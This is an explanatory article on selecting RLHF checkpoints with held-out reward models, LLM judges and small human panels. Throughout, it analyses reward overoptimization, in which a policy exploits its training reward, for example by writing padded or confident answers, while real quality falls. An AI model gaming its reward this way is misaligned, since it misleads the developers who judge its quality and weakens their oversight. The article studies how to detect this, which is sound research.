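# Choosing RLHF checkpoints with held-out reward models, LLM judges and small human evaluations

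## Why can the training reward not choose the checkpoint?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict which one they will choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses get higher scores from the second model. This takes hundreds or thousands of steps. Developers save copies of the policy along the way, called checkpoints, and have to pick one at the end.

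Training produces a reward score at every step, but this score only approximates what people want, and after enough training it keeps rising while the responses get worse. The checkpoint with the highest training reward is therefore usually a late one, whether or not its responses are good. Developers instead compare checkpoints using an evaluator that training did not optimise the model against, which can be a separately trained reward model, a stronger language model acting as judge, or a few human raters.

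### From comparisons to checkpoints

OpenAI developed the standard RLHF recipe. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows general instructions. The policy first learns to imitate human-written demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). Labellers then compare responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, labellers from a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

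The reward model turns these comparisons into a number. It is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single score, r, for a prompt and a response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j depends only on the gap between their scores:

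P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A response that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Reward-model training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over the comparisons. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own, and the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable until they are on a common scale.

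In the last stage the policy writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in both OpenAI projects) makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person rates these responses as training goes on. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own responses is the KL distance, measured in nats. At 7 nats, a typical response from the policy is about e⁷, or 1,100, times more likely under the policy than under the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of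 answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, give a typical schedule of 1,000 training steps with a save every 100, for ten checkpoints in total. They say that quality varies drastically, even between neighbouring checkpoints. Taking the last checkpoint is common practice. Taking the one with the best training reward requires almost no extra work, since the rewards are already logged.

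### Overoptimization is not overfitting

Overoptimization is the stage of training when the training reward still rises but gold quality, the quality we care about, falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting. Lambert distinguishes them by how the score that improves differs from the score that gets worse. In overfitting, both scores measure the same task on different data, and the model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In overoptimization, the policy earns more reward on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward doesn't quite measure the right thing. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without helping more, and rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

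Scoring the checkpoints on unseen prompts with the *same* reward model is a good test for overfitting but a poor one for overoptimization, because the reward model's errors carry over to the new prompts.

Nguyen and colleagues trained small models on maths problems, with a reward for correct answers. When they trained on a set of grade-school word problems, choosing the checkpoint with the best training reward, the one with the best validation reward or the last one gave accuracies within about five points of each other, and the order of these rules changed from benchmark to benchmark. The selection problem there looks more like noise than a faulty reward. A learned reward model leaves much more room for the reward to be faulty, and training on preferences without a separate reward model does not remove that problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes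 similar degradation in methods that do this.

The reward curve can mislead even when the reward is broadly sound. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, reports that the training score lagged behind real capability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. The score also reads zero on steps where every answer in a group gets the same result, even though nothing has converged. A flat reward is therefore weak evidence that the policy has stopped changing. The collection recommends basing decisions on a separate held-out evaluation.

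### Measuring the rise and fall

Observing overoptimization directly requires measuring gold quality at many points in training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost with a synthetic setup that most later work has copied. They replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they call the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

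The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, a pattern that Stiennon and colleagues had already seen with human labellers. For reinforcement learning, with d standing for the square root of the KL distance, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, and the logarithm is natural. Roughly, α determines how much optimisation improves the score, and β determines how quickly the gains erode. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fit probably fails very close to d = 0, where the formula has an infinite slope.

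The peak follows from setting the derivative to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1

At the peak, α − β log d equals β, so the highest gold score is β times d. For example, if α = 0.8 and β = 0.4 (illustrative values, not the paper's fits), then log d = 1 and the peak is at d ≈ 2.72.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Gold score | Shortfall from the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.0 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
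| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 4.00 | 16.0 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 5.00 | 25.0 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| 7.00 | 49.0 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

If these five rows were the saved checkpoints, the last column would be the *selection regret* of each choice, which is the gold quality of the best checkpoint minus that of the chosen one. The training reward is highest at d = 7, so choosing by it gives a regret of 0.94 out of a possible 1.09 and loses almost all the benefit of training.

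The top of the curve is flat, though, whatever the values of α and β. If x is the distance divided by the distance at the peak, the formula gives a gold score of x(1 − log x) times the peak score. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the gain, going to twice the peak distance keeps 61%, and at 2.72 times the peak distance no gain remains.

Without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues saw KL distance grow roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps with a save every 100 and the peak at step 400, the checkpoints at 300 and 500 would each keep about 97% of the peak gain, and the final one would keep about 21%. An evaluator can therefore miss the best checkpoint by one save in either direction with little harm, but it has to detect a policy that has run far past the peak. If it must err, choosing a checkpoint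 that is too early is safer than choosing one that is too late.

### Why not stop at a known distance?

If the curve has a known formula, one might hope to compute the right KL distance in advance and skip the evaluator. The difficulty is that α and β come from gold scores, which are exactly what a developer lacks, and the peak moves around from one setup to another. Gao and colleagues found that α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew while β shrank. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.32 moves the peak from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48. (The size of the policy mattered much less: policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance.)

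The right KL limit also depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a bound in which the achievable gain grows like the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance allowed. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more distance doesn't increase the achievable gain and risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold gain, although plain log M did nearly as well at 99.0%. They optimized by picking or reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy, so the exact law may not carry over to RLHF runs. Still, a KL limit that worked with many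 comparisons is probably too loose with few.

The KL penalty does not solve this problem either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL distance, so it acted like early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, the developer has to choose the penalty strength λ instead of the training step, and still needs a measure of quality to do so.

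Some errors in the training reward would not stop it from picking the right checkpoint. Suppose the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimisation would then partly select for noise, so each point of proxy gain would bring less than a point of real gain, or half a point if the noise varied as much as the gold score. But the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy did, so the training reward would rank the checkpoints correctly even though its scores were inflated.

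So ordinary noise cannot account for the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to responses that move outside the range the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on rewards built from lists of criteria, makes a related point mathematically. If a proxy reverses the ranking of only the best responses, results can look acceptable at small KL distances, but the win rate (the share of prompts on which one model's response beats another's) collapses as the distance grows. A reward model can therefore be accurate on most text and still fail on the text that a well-trained policy writes.

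In the synthetic setup, the gold model and the proxies are all reward models with the same architecture, and Gao and colleagues note that correlation between these models might keep the results from transferring to real human raters. The experiment also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

### Repeated rounds

All of this describes one round of training against one fixed reward model. Developers often repeat the cycle: they collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula would imply for k equal rounds, assuming that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up:

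R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k rounds, the same derivation puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. Four rounds would raise the illustrative peak from 1.09 to 4.35. However, the paper says that this result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million, and eight random seeds for nearly every variant. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth, the gold scores of policies restarted from the supervised model stayed above zero even at high KL distances. But the gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in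 every variant.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each time from the supervised model worked best. Carrying the last policy forward, the procedure closest to the assumption of additive distances, worked badly because a policy that had overoptimized early was hard to recover. Repetition therefore makes overshooting less harmful in later rounds if each round restarts from the supervised model, but if the next round starts from the chosen checkpoint, a bad early choice stays in the model.

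Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, not only their averages. In every round, the distributions moved apart again at high KL distances. The training reward is a better guide in a late round than in the first, but it is still the score that training optimises.

### Three evaluators

A held-out reward model is the nearest substitute for the training reward. Developers train it separately and never optimise against it. Lambert, for example, illustrates splitting the preference data in half to train one model for the reward and another for testing. A held-out model can score thousands of responses quickly. Ouyang and colleagues did something similar at an earlier stage, choosing their final supervised model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. Validation loss began to worsen after one pass through the data, but both the reward-model score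 and human ratings improved with further passes. No policy had trained against the reward model at that stage. Once PPO has spent a whole run raising that score, it is no longer an independent check. It is less clear whether a second model trained on similar data is independent enough.

An LLM judge is a language model, usually stronger than the policy, prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. It doesn't need its own preference data, and a developer can change the grading criteria by rewriting the instructions. Some developers give it a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt that the judge marks as met or unmet. However, the judge has its own biases, and some runs already use an LLM grader as the training reward, so in those runs the judge and the reward may be much the same.

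Human ratings come closest to measuring the preferences RLHF is meant to serve. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgements of the final system, alongside adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Human rating is slow and expensive, so a panel that scores checkpoints is normally small, and its members disagree. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. With that much disagreement, a few raters judging a few dozen prompts are unlikely to distinguish two checkpoints near the flat top of the curve, though they may well notice a checkpoint so far past the peak that its quality has dropped sharply.

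## What does it mean for an evaluator to agree with gold quality?

Researchers measure agreement between an evaluator and gold quality in at least four ways. An evaluator can do well on one measure and badly on another, so a developer can't tell from a figure such as "75% agreement with humans" whether the evaluator will choose a good checkpoint.

### Four measures of agreement

The most common measure is *accuracy on response pairs*. People compare two responses to the same prompt, the evaluator scores both, and accuracy is the share of pairs on which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Guessing gives 50%. The pairs usually come from a mix of models, and the calculation doesn't take into account which model wrote which response.

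*Rank correlation* measures how closely the order of the checkpoints by the evaluator's average scores matches their gold order. One version, Kendall's τ, is the number of checkpoint pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Another, Spearman's ρ, is the correlation between the checkpoints' rank numbers in the two orderings. Both range from −1 for an exact reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

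*Peak distance* is the gap between the checkpoint the evaluator scores highest and the one with the highest gold quality, measured in training steps or in d (the square root of the KL distance). *Selection regret* is the gold quality lost by choosing the first checkpoint instead of the second.

A developer wants to keep regret small, because only one checkpoint goes forward and the order of the rest doesn't matter. The five example checkpoints from the previous section, at d = 2, 2.72, 4, 5 and 7, show how far regret and rank correlation can diverge. Suppose one evaluator ranks the last checkpoint first and orders the other four correctly. It gets six of the ten pairs right, so τ is 0.2, but its regret is 0.94, the worst possible. Another evaluator ranks the best checkpoint first and reverses the other four, so its τ is −0.2 but its regret is zero. With ten checkpoints, an evaluator could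 rank the worst one first and still have a τ of 0.6.

Peak distance is a better measure of agreement, but how much quality is lost by missing the peak depends on the shape of the curve. Overshooting the example peak by 2.72 units of d loses 39% of the gain from training. In a run that peaks ten times as far out, the same overshoot loses less than 1%.

Regret also needs a baseline. Picking at random from the five checkpoints gives an average regret of 0.28, so choosing by training reward, with a regret of 0.94, is much worse than chance. In a run that never overoptimizes, the last checkpoint has zero regret, so picking it is no evidence that an evaluator works. Each run yields only one regret figure, and computing it requires gold scores for every checkpoint. This is presumably why most studies report a measure that is easier to compute.

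### Bias that changes during training

To see when the cheaper measures mislead, it helps to split the evaluator's average score for checkpoint t into three parts:

E(t) = G(t) + b(t) + ε(t)

G(t) is gold quality. The bias b(t) is the error that would remain with unlimited prompts and ratings. The sampling noise ε(t) comes from having a limited number of them and shrinks as more are added.

Choosing between checkpoints t and u depends only on the difference between their scores:

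E(t) − E(u) = [G(t) − G(u)] + [b(t) − b(u)] + [ε(t) − ε(u)]

An evaluator that overrates every checkpoint by two points picks the same checkpoint as an unbiased one, and so does an evaluator that doubles every score. But a bias that varies between checkpoints can change which one it picks.

There is a simple limit on the damage. Leave out the noise, and let m be the best checkpoint and c the evaluator's choice. Since c scores at least as high as m, G(c) + b(c) ≥ G(m) + b(m), and therefore

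regret = G(m) − G(c) ≤ b(c) − b(m)

So regret is never larger than the amount by which the bias favours the chosen checkpoint over the best one.

In the running example, gold quality is d(0.8 − 0.4 log d), with its peak at d = 2.72. Suppose the bias rises by s for each unit of d, perhaps because the evaluator likes long answers and the policy's answers keep getting longer. The evaluator's score is then d(0.8 + s − 0.4 log d). This is the same curve with a larger α, so its peak is at

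d = 2.72 × exp(s/0.4)

| Bias per unit of d (s) | Chosen d | KL distance (nats) | Gold score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.28 | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 12.2 | 1.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 5.75 | 33.1 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 | 1.09 |

A small slope does little harm because the curve is flat at the top. At s = 0.1, the choice moves 28% further out but loses less than 4% of the gain. However, regret at first grows roughly with the square of s, and the loss reaches 47% at s = 0.3 and the whole gain by s = 0.4.

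The share of the gain lost depends on the ratio of s to β, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that β is smaller for larger training reward models. If β were 0.32 instead of 0.4, a slope of 0.3 would lose 84% of the gain. An evaluator that was good enough for one run may therefore fail on the next, at least if the developer trains long enough to reach the later peak.

### Accurate judges that pick the wrong winner

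Pair accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not which checkpoint the errors favour. Suppose checkpoint B truly beats checkpoint A on 55% of prompts. A judge that errs at random on 30% of prompts gives B a win rate of 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52%, which is too low but still identifies the better checkpoint, given enough prompts. A second judge errs on only 10% of prompts, but always in A's favour. It gives B a win rate of 45% and picks A, and more prompts would not correct this. The first judge is therefore better for choosing between these checkpoints, even though its accuracy is 70% and the second judge's is 90%.

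In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make this argument for ranking language models in general. They tested 48 judges, including reward models, on responses from 63 systems, and found that judges with higher pair accuracy on a standard benchmark did not always rank the systems better.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) found errors of both kinds in current models. Five LLM judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the responses of two anonymous models. All five agreed poorly with individual votes, with Cohen's κ between 0.05 and 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But for the two judges with the highest κ, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, most disagreements with voters averaged out, and they ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did (τ = 0.89). On 22 of the 23 pairs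 of systems with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts were enough for them to reproduce that preference reliably.

The other three judges did not settle on the human preference for 6, 8 and 16 of those pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Han and Kim interpret this as bias, which more verdicts cannot remove. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the five on this test, favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did. Within one training run, a bias towards long answers would matter more than a bias towards one developer, because every checkpoint comes from the same developer and the developer bias would be close to constant.

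### Choosing an answer and choosing a checkpoint

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a related decision, best-of-n selection, in which a system generates several responses to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The judge, GPT-5, scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but it picked the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing. On the paper's *recovery* scale, where random choice is 0% and perfect choice is 100%, the judge reached 21%.

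Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% of the variance in the judge's scores. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge can give all of those answers low scores without being able to identify the best of four. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it gave two responses to the same prompt equal scores 67% of the time.

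Asking the judge to compare responses directly broke most of those ties. In a test on 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% to 61%. But in smaller tests where the judge compared all four responses with one another, recovery was lower than with plain scoring.

Landesberg also found that easy cases inflate the judge's overall correlation. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses to the test raised it from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating the good ones. In a pilot where all four responses came from one model, the overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%. The recovery figure is very rough because the pilot had only 24 prompts, but the pilot comes closest to comparing checkpoints, whose responses are much alike.

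Choosing a checkpoint means ranking whole systems. Landesberg treats this as a different use from best-of-n, and says overall agreement can be the right measure for it. But if every checkpoint answers the same prompts, a hard prompt lowers all their averages, so agreement about which prompts are hard is no more useful than in best-of-n. Errors on individual responses are less of a problem, because they average out over hundreds of prompts unless they favour one checkpoint. An evaluator with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 is a poor best-of-4 selector but might be good enough to rank checkpoints, provided its errors are unrelated to how long the policy has trained. Landesberg didn't test that condition because the study excluded repeated optimisation.

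Recovery does carry over. It equals one minus the ratio of the evaluator's regret to the average regret of a random choice. In the five-checkpoint example, the training reward has a recovery of about −240%.

### Predicting how training will turn out

Reward-model researchers usually ask which test scores predict that a reward model will *train* a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces a benchmark for this, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It has two parts, a set of 16,038 human preferences between responses from 20 models and a set of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt.

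One experiment tested which scores mattered by having nine reward models each pick preferred and rejected responses to the same 8,000 prompts. Each reward model's choices were then used to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning loop. Chatbot Arena users compared the nine resulting models blind, along with three models without this training, and cast 12,190 votes.

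Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of how well the trained policies did. The benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the human scores, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when each reward model was scored on its weaker prompt categories. Rank correlation across the 20 models had almost no predictive value. On hard prompts, for example, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as the voters (ρ = 0.95) but got only 56.6% of individual pairs right. The policy trained with it scored 1173, compared with 1178 before training.

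A checkpoint evaluator has to rank averages, whereas a training signal has to rank single responses to the same prompt. Accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for choosing an evaluator. On the same hard prompts, the baseline NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just rewards length, got 59.8% of pairs right and beat the Skywork model, but it ranked the 20 models poorly (ρ = 0.34). In their online summary of the benchmark, Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit training and rank correlation may suit evaluation.

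The evidence is also limited. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also note that they tested only one base model, and that PPO may overoptimize more than DPO does.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested both best-of-n and PPO in a synthetic setup. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, then used each as gold for the other nine. For all 90 combinations, they compared the proxy's accuracy with its *policy regret*, the gold reward lost by training against the proxy instead of against gold. Unlike selection regret, which compares checkpoints within one run, policy regret compares the outcomes of two runs. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and their measure of policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with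 similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

Independent, normally distributed noise would not produce that scatter, because accuracy would then determine the loss exactly. In the earlier example, where noise halves the real gain, accuracy would always be 75%. Wen and colleagues found outliers from this relationship. Under heavy optimisation, the gold score barely fell in some combinations but clearly fell in others of similar accuracy. Accuracy on a fixed test set measures how often a reward model errs. Choosing a checkpoint also requires knowing whether the errors become more common, or more one-sided, in the kind of text that training produces.

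For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test pairs set top-ranked responses against middling ones. Drawing the responses from the model that was later optimised brought no consistent improvement. This suggests testing a checkpoint evaluator on pairs of good and fairly good responses, and worrying less about which model wrote them. These results come from a synthetic setup, so the advice still needs checking against human ratings.

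### Checkpoints are closer together than models

Most published agreement figures come from models that differ widely in quality. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, ranked 18 models with LLM judges, and the best judges reached a Spearman correlation above 0.9 with Chatbot Arena. When they kept only pairs of models with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs too close for the human votes to separate, agreement fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on one prompt set, agreement dropped by 25 points for models about 40 Arena rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger model wins about 56% of the time. They point out that developers widely use such judges to compare checkpoints fine-tuned from the same model, which are often this close.

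The range of systems in a test affects the correlation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, warns that adding systems of varied quality can inflate rank correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones. A developer could accidentally do the same by including the starting policy and several early checkpoints. The correlation could then be high because the evaluator can detect that training helped, even if it can't detect where training stopped helping, which the developer needs to know to choose a checkpoint.

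Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed reference carries a similar risk. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual tests of LLM judges differ substantially from how developers use the judges. Judges that compared each system with a single reference model ranked systems well only within certain ranges of capability, even when their overall correlation was high. In an RLHF run, the natural reference is the starting model. If most later checkpoints beat it on nearly every prompt, their win rates will all be close to 100%, and comparing the leading checkpoints directly will separate them better.

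## How well does a held-out reward model find the best checkpoint?

A held-out reward model can reveal that a policy has begun to exploit its training reward. Its ability to identify the best checkpoint is much less certain, because researchers have mostly compared the training and held-out reward curves without measuring how much quality a developer would lose by choosing a checkpoint by its held-out reward.

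The method borrows the train/test split from supervised learning:

1. Divide the preference data in two by prompt, so that no prompt has comparisons in both parts.
2. Train one reward model on each part.
3. Run reinforcement learning against the first model only, saving checkpoints along the way.
4. Have every checkpoint answer the same set of unseen prompts, and score the answers with both models.
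5. Put the two sets of scores on a common scale, average them for each checkpoint and plot both curves. The checkpoint at the top of the held-out curve is the choice.

The common scale in step 5 is necessary because a raw reward has no fixed zero. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recentred each model by subtracting its average score on a separate set of several thousand samples. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, also divided by the standard deviation, so that every model's scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on its training data. If scores are only recentred and the held-out model gives less extreme scores than the training reward, the two curves will drift apart as the policy improves, even without exploitation. Choosing the highest point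 of the held-out curve needs neither correction, since shifting or stretching a curve doesn't change which checkpoint is at its peak.

### Anthropic's train and test models

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this experiment. They split their preference data 50:50 and trained separate reward models, which they call preference models, on each half. They then trained policies against the "train" models and scored them with the "test" models throughout training.

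Two sets of runs each trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set, all seven policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, while in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Test models of the same seven sizes scored every policy, for 7 × 7 evaluations per set.

In every case the train and test scores agreed closely at first and then separated, with the test model giving the lower score. In the run the paper highlights, they began to separate after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues conclude that reward models become easier to exploit at higher scores, and that larger ones are more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

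At 200,000 samples, larger test models also showed a larger score difference between small and large policies. Bai and colleagues take this to mean that large models are much better at telling policies apart. That is plausible, but a larger difference shows only that a model predicts stronger preferences, not that its predictions are right. The policies also differed in size by a factor of 4,000, so they were much easier to tell apart than two neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

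Two details limit how far the result applies to current training. The policies could write at most 32 tokens per response, which left little room for the padding that reward models often favour. Almost all the comparisons were of responses by 52-billion-parameter models, so the smaller policies wrote text unlike most of what the reward models had learned from.

Bai and colleagues say the experiment is not conclusive, because the train and test models may have "correlated robustness failures", where both give the same bad response a high score. The two models were trained on different comparisons, but these were of the same kind and came from the same pool of raters, and the models share their pretraining. They say a more rigorous test is to have people compare snapshots of the policy, which they also did for a later run.

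### The gap between the curves does not locate the peak

The gap between the two curves shows how far the training reward has become inflated, but it does not directly measure harm, because inflation can begin long before quality falls. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the optimised reward model and a held-out reference model as a measure of the degree of overoptimization.

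Ordinary noise in the training reward model is enough to produce a gap between its scores and those of a held-out model with different noise. The noise inflates the training reward while gold quality keeps rising, so the gap widens steadily even when the last checkpoint is the best one.

The running example shows the problem when there really is a peak. Gold quality there is d(0.8 − 0.4 log d). Suppose the training reward rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. (Bai and colleagues did find a roughly straight line between reward and d for much of training.) The excess of the training reward over gold quality is then

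excess = 1.2d − d(0.8 − 0.4 log d) = 0.4d(1 + log d)

At d = 1 the excess is already a third of the training reward, but stopping there would give up 26% of the available gain. The excess keeps growing through the true peak at d = 2.72, with no unusual change there.

So the developer should look at the top of the held-out curve and ignore the gap. However, this works only if the held-out model is nearly free of the training reward's errors. Let q be the share of the excess that the held-out model also awards, so that its score is gold quality plus q times the excess. Setting the derivative to zero puts its peak at

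log d = (1 + 2q) / (1 − q)

| Share of the excess (q) | Chosen d | Regret | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3.18 | 0.02 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 3.79 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.20 | 5.75 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 1.09 | 100% |

When q is 0.25, the held-out model catches three quarters of the exploitation, but the checkpoint it scores highest is still no better than the starting model. The two curves diverge widely, so a developer would have good reason to think the check was working while making a very bad choice. The exact threshold for q depends on the invented numbers, especially how steeply the training reward climbs.

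### Do two models trained on separate data agree?

Go and colleagues used disjoint halves to compare a standard 3-billion-parameter reward model with their compositional preference model. In the compositional model, a prompted language model rates each response on 13 features, such as readability and factuality, and a logistic regression combines those ratings and the response's length into one score.

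For each kind of preference model (PM), they trained two copies, PM A and PM B, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They generated 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, used PM A to select the best of n, and measured how far its score for the chosen response exceeded PM B's. For the standard model, this difference grew as n increased to 256, while the scores from the two compositional copies stayed much closer together. Swapping the roles of A and B did not change the result.

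The standard model's result agrees with Anthropic's finding that an ordinary reward model overrates the responses it selects, and that a second model trained on other data can detect this. The overrating occurs even under fairly light optimisation, since picking the best of 256 responses corresponds to a KL distance of only about 4.5 nats.

The compositional result is harder to interpret, because a small gap can mean that both models are right or that both are wrong in the same way. The two compositional copies get their feature ratings from the same language model and differ only in 14 fitted coefficients. If that language model overrates confident nonsense, both copies will too. The compositional models again did better when Go and colleagues tested them against gold reward models, so shared error doesn't fully explain the small gap. A second copy of such a model would still be a poor held-out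 evaluator, because it agrees so closely with the first.

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, repeated the test with features that a language model pipeline found automatically. On a dataset of human-written answers to online questions, the most consistent pair of models used only five features, which predicted human preferences with 61.9% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for fifty features. But when each model picked the best of several responses, an LLM judge preferred the five-feature model's pick to a random alternative 65% of the time, and the fifty-feature model's pick only 55% of the time. A developer can evidently learn something from agreement between halves that accuracy doesn't show, but agreement cannot replace a comparison with gold quality.

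### WARM's control reward

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, came closer to how a developer would use a second reward model. They averaged the weights of several reward models to make the training reward harder to exploit. To test whether this worked, they tracked each summarisation run with a separate, larger reward model, whose score they call the *control reward*. On a test set of 92,000 comparisons from varied policies, this model scored the preferred summary higher in 80.1% of pairs, compared with roughly 76% for the individual training reward models.

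The control reward rose and then collapsed. A useful held-out evaluator should show this pattern if the policy was getting worse. Averaging more reward models delayed the collapse.

Ramé and colleagues also used a large language model, PaLM-L, to compare the summaries in pairs, which gives some evidence on whether the control reward was right. The best policy in these comparisons was a checkpoint from step 3,500 of a run that used an average of six reward models. It beat the starting model on 99.8% of prompts. One of the researchers says on the *WARM* discussion page at Hugging Face that the control reward was consistent with PaLM-L's results.

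The two measures may have ranked the strongest policies differently, though. By the control reward, averaging more models improved results and delayed the collapse. In the PaLM-L comparisons, averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse but did not raise the peak. This would fit a control reward that reliably identifies collapsed policies but is less reliable among the strongest ones. However, the paper does not report which checkpoint the control reward would have chosen in each run, or how far that checkpoint would have fallen short of the best one.

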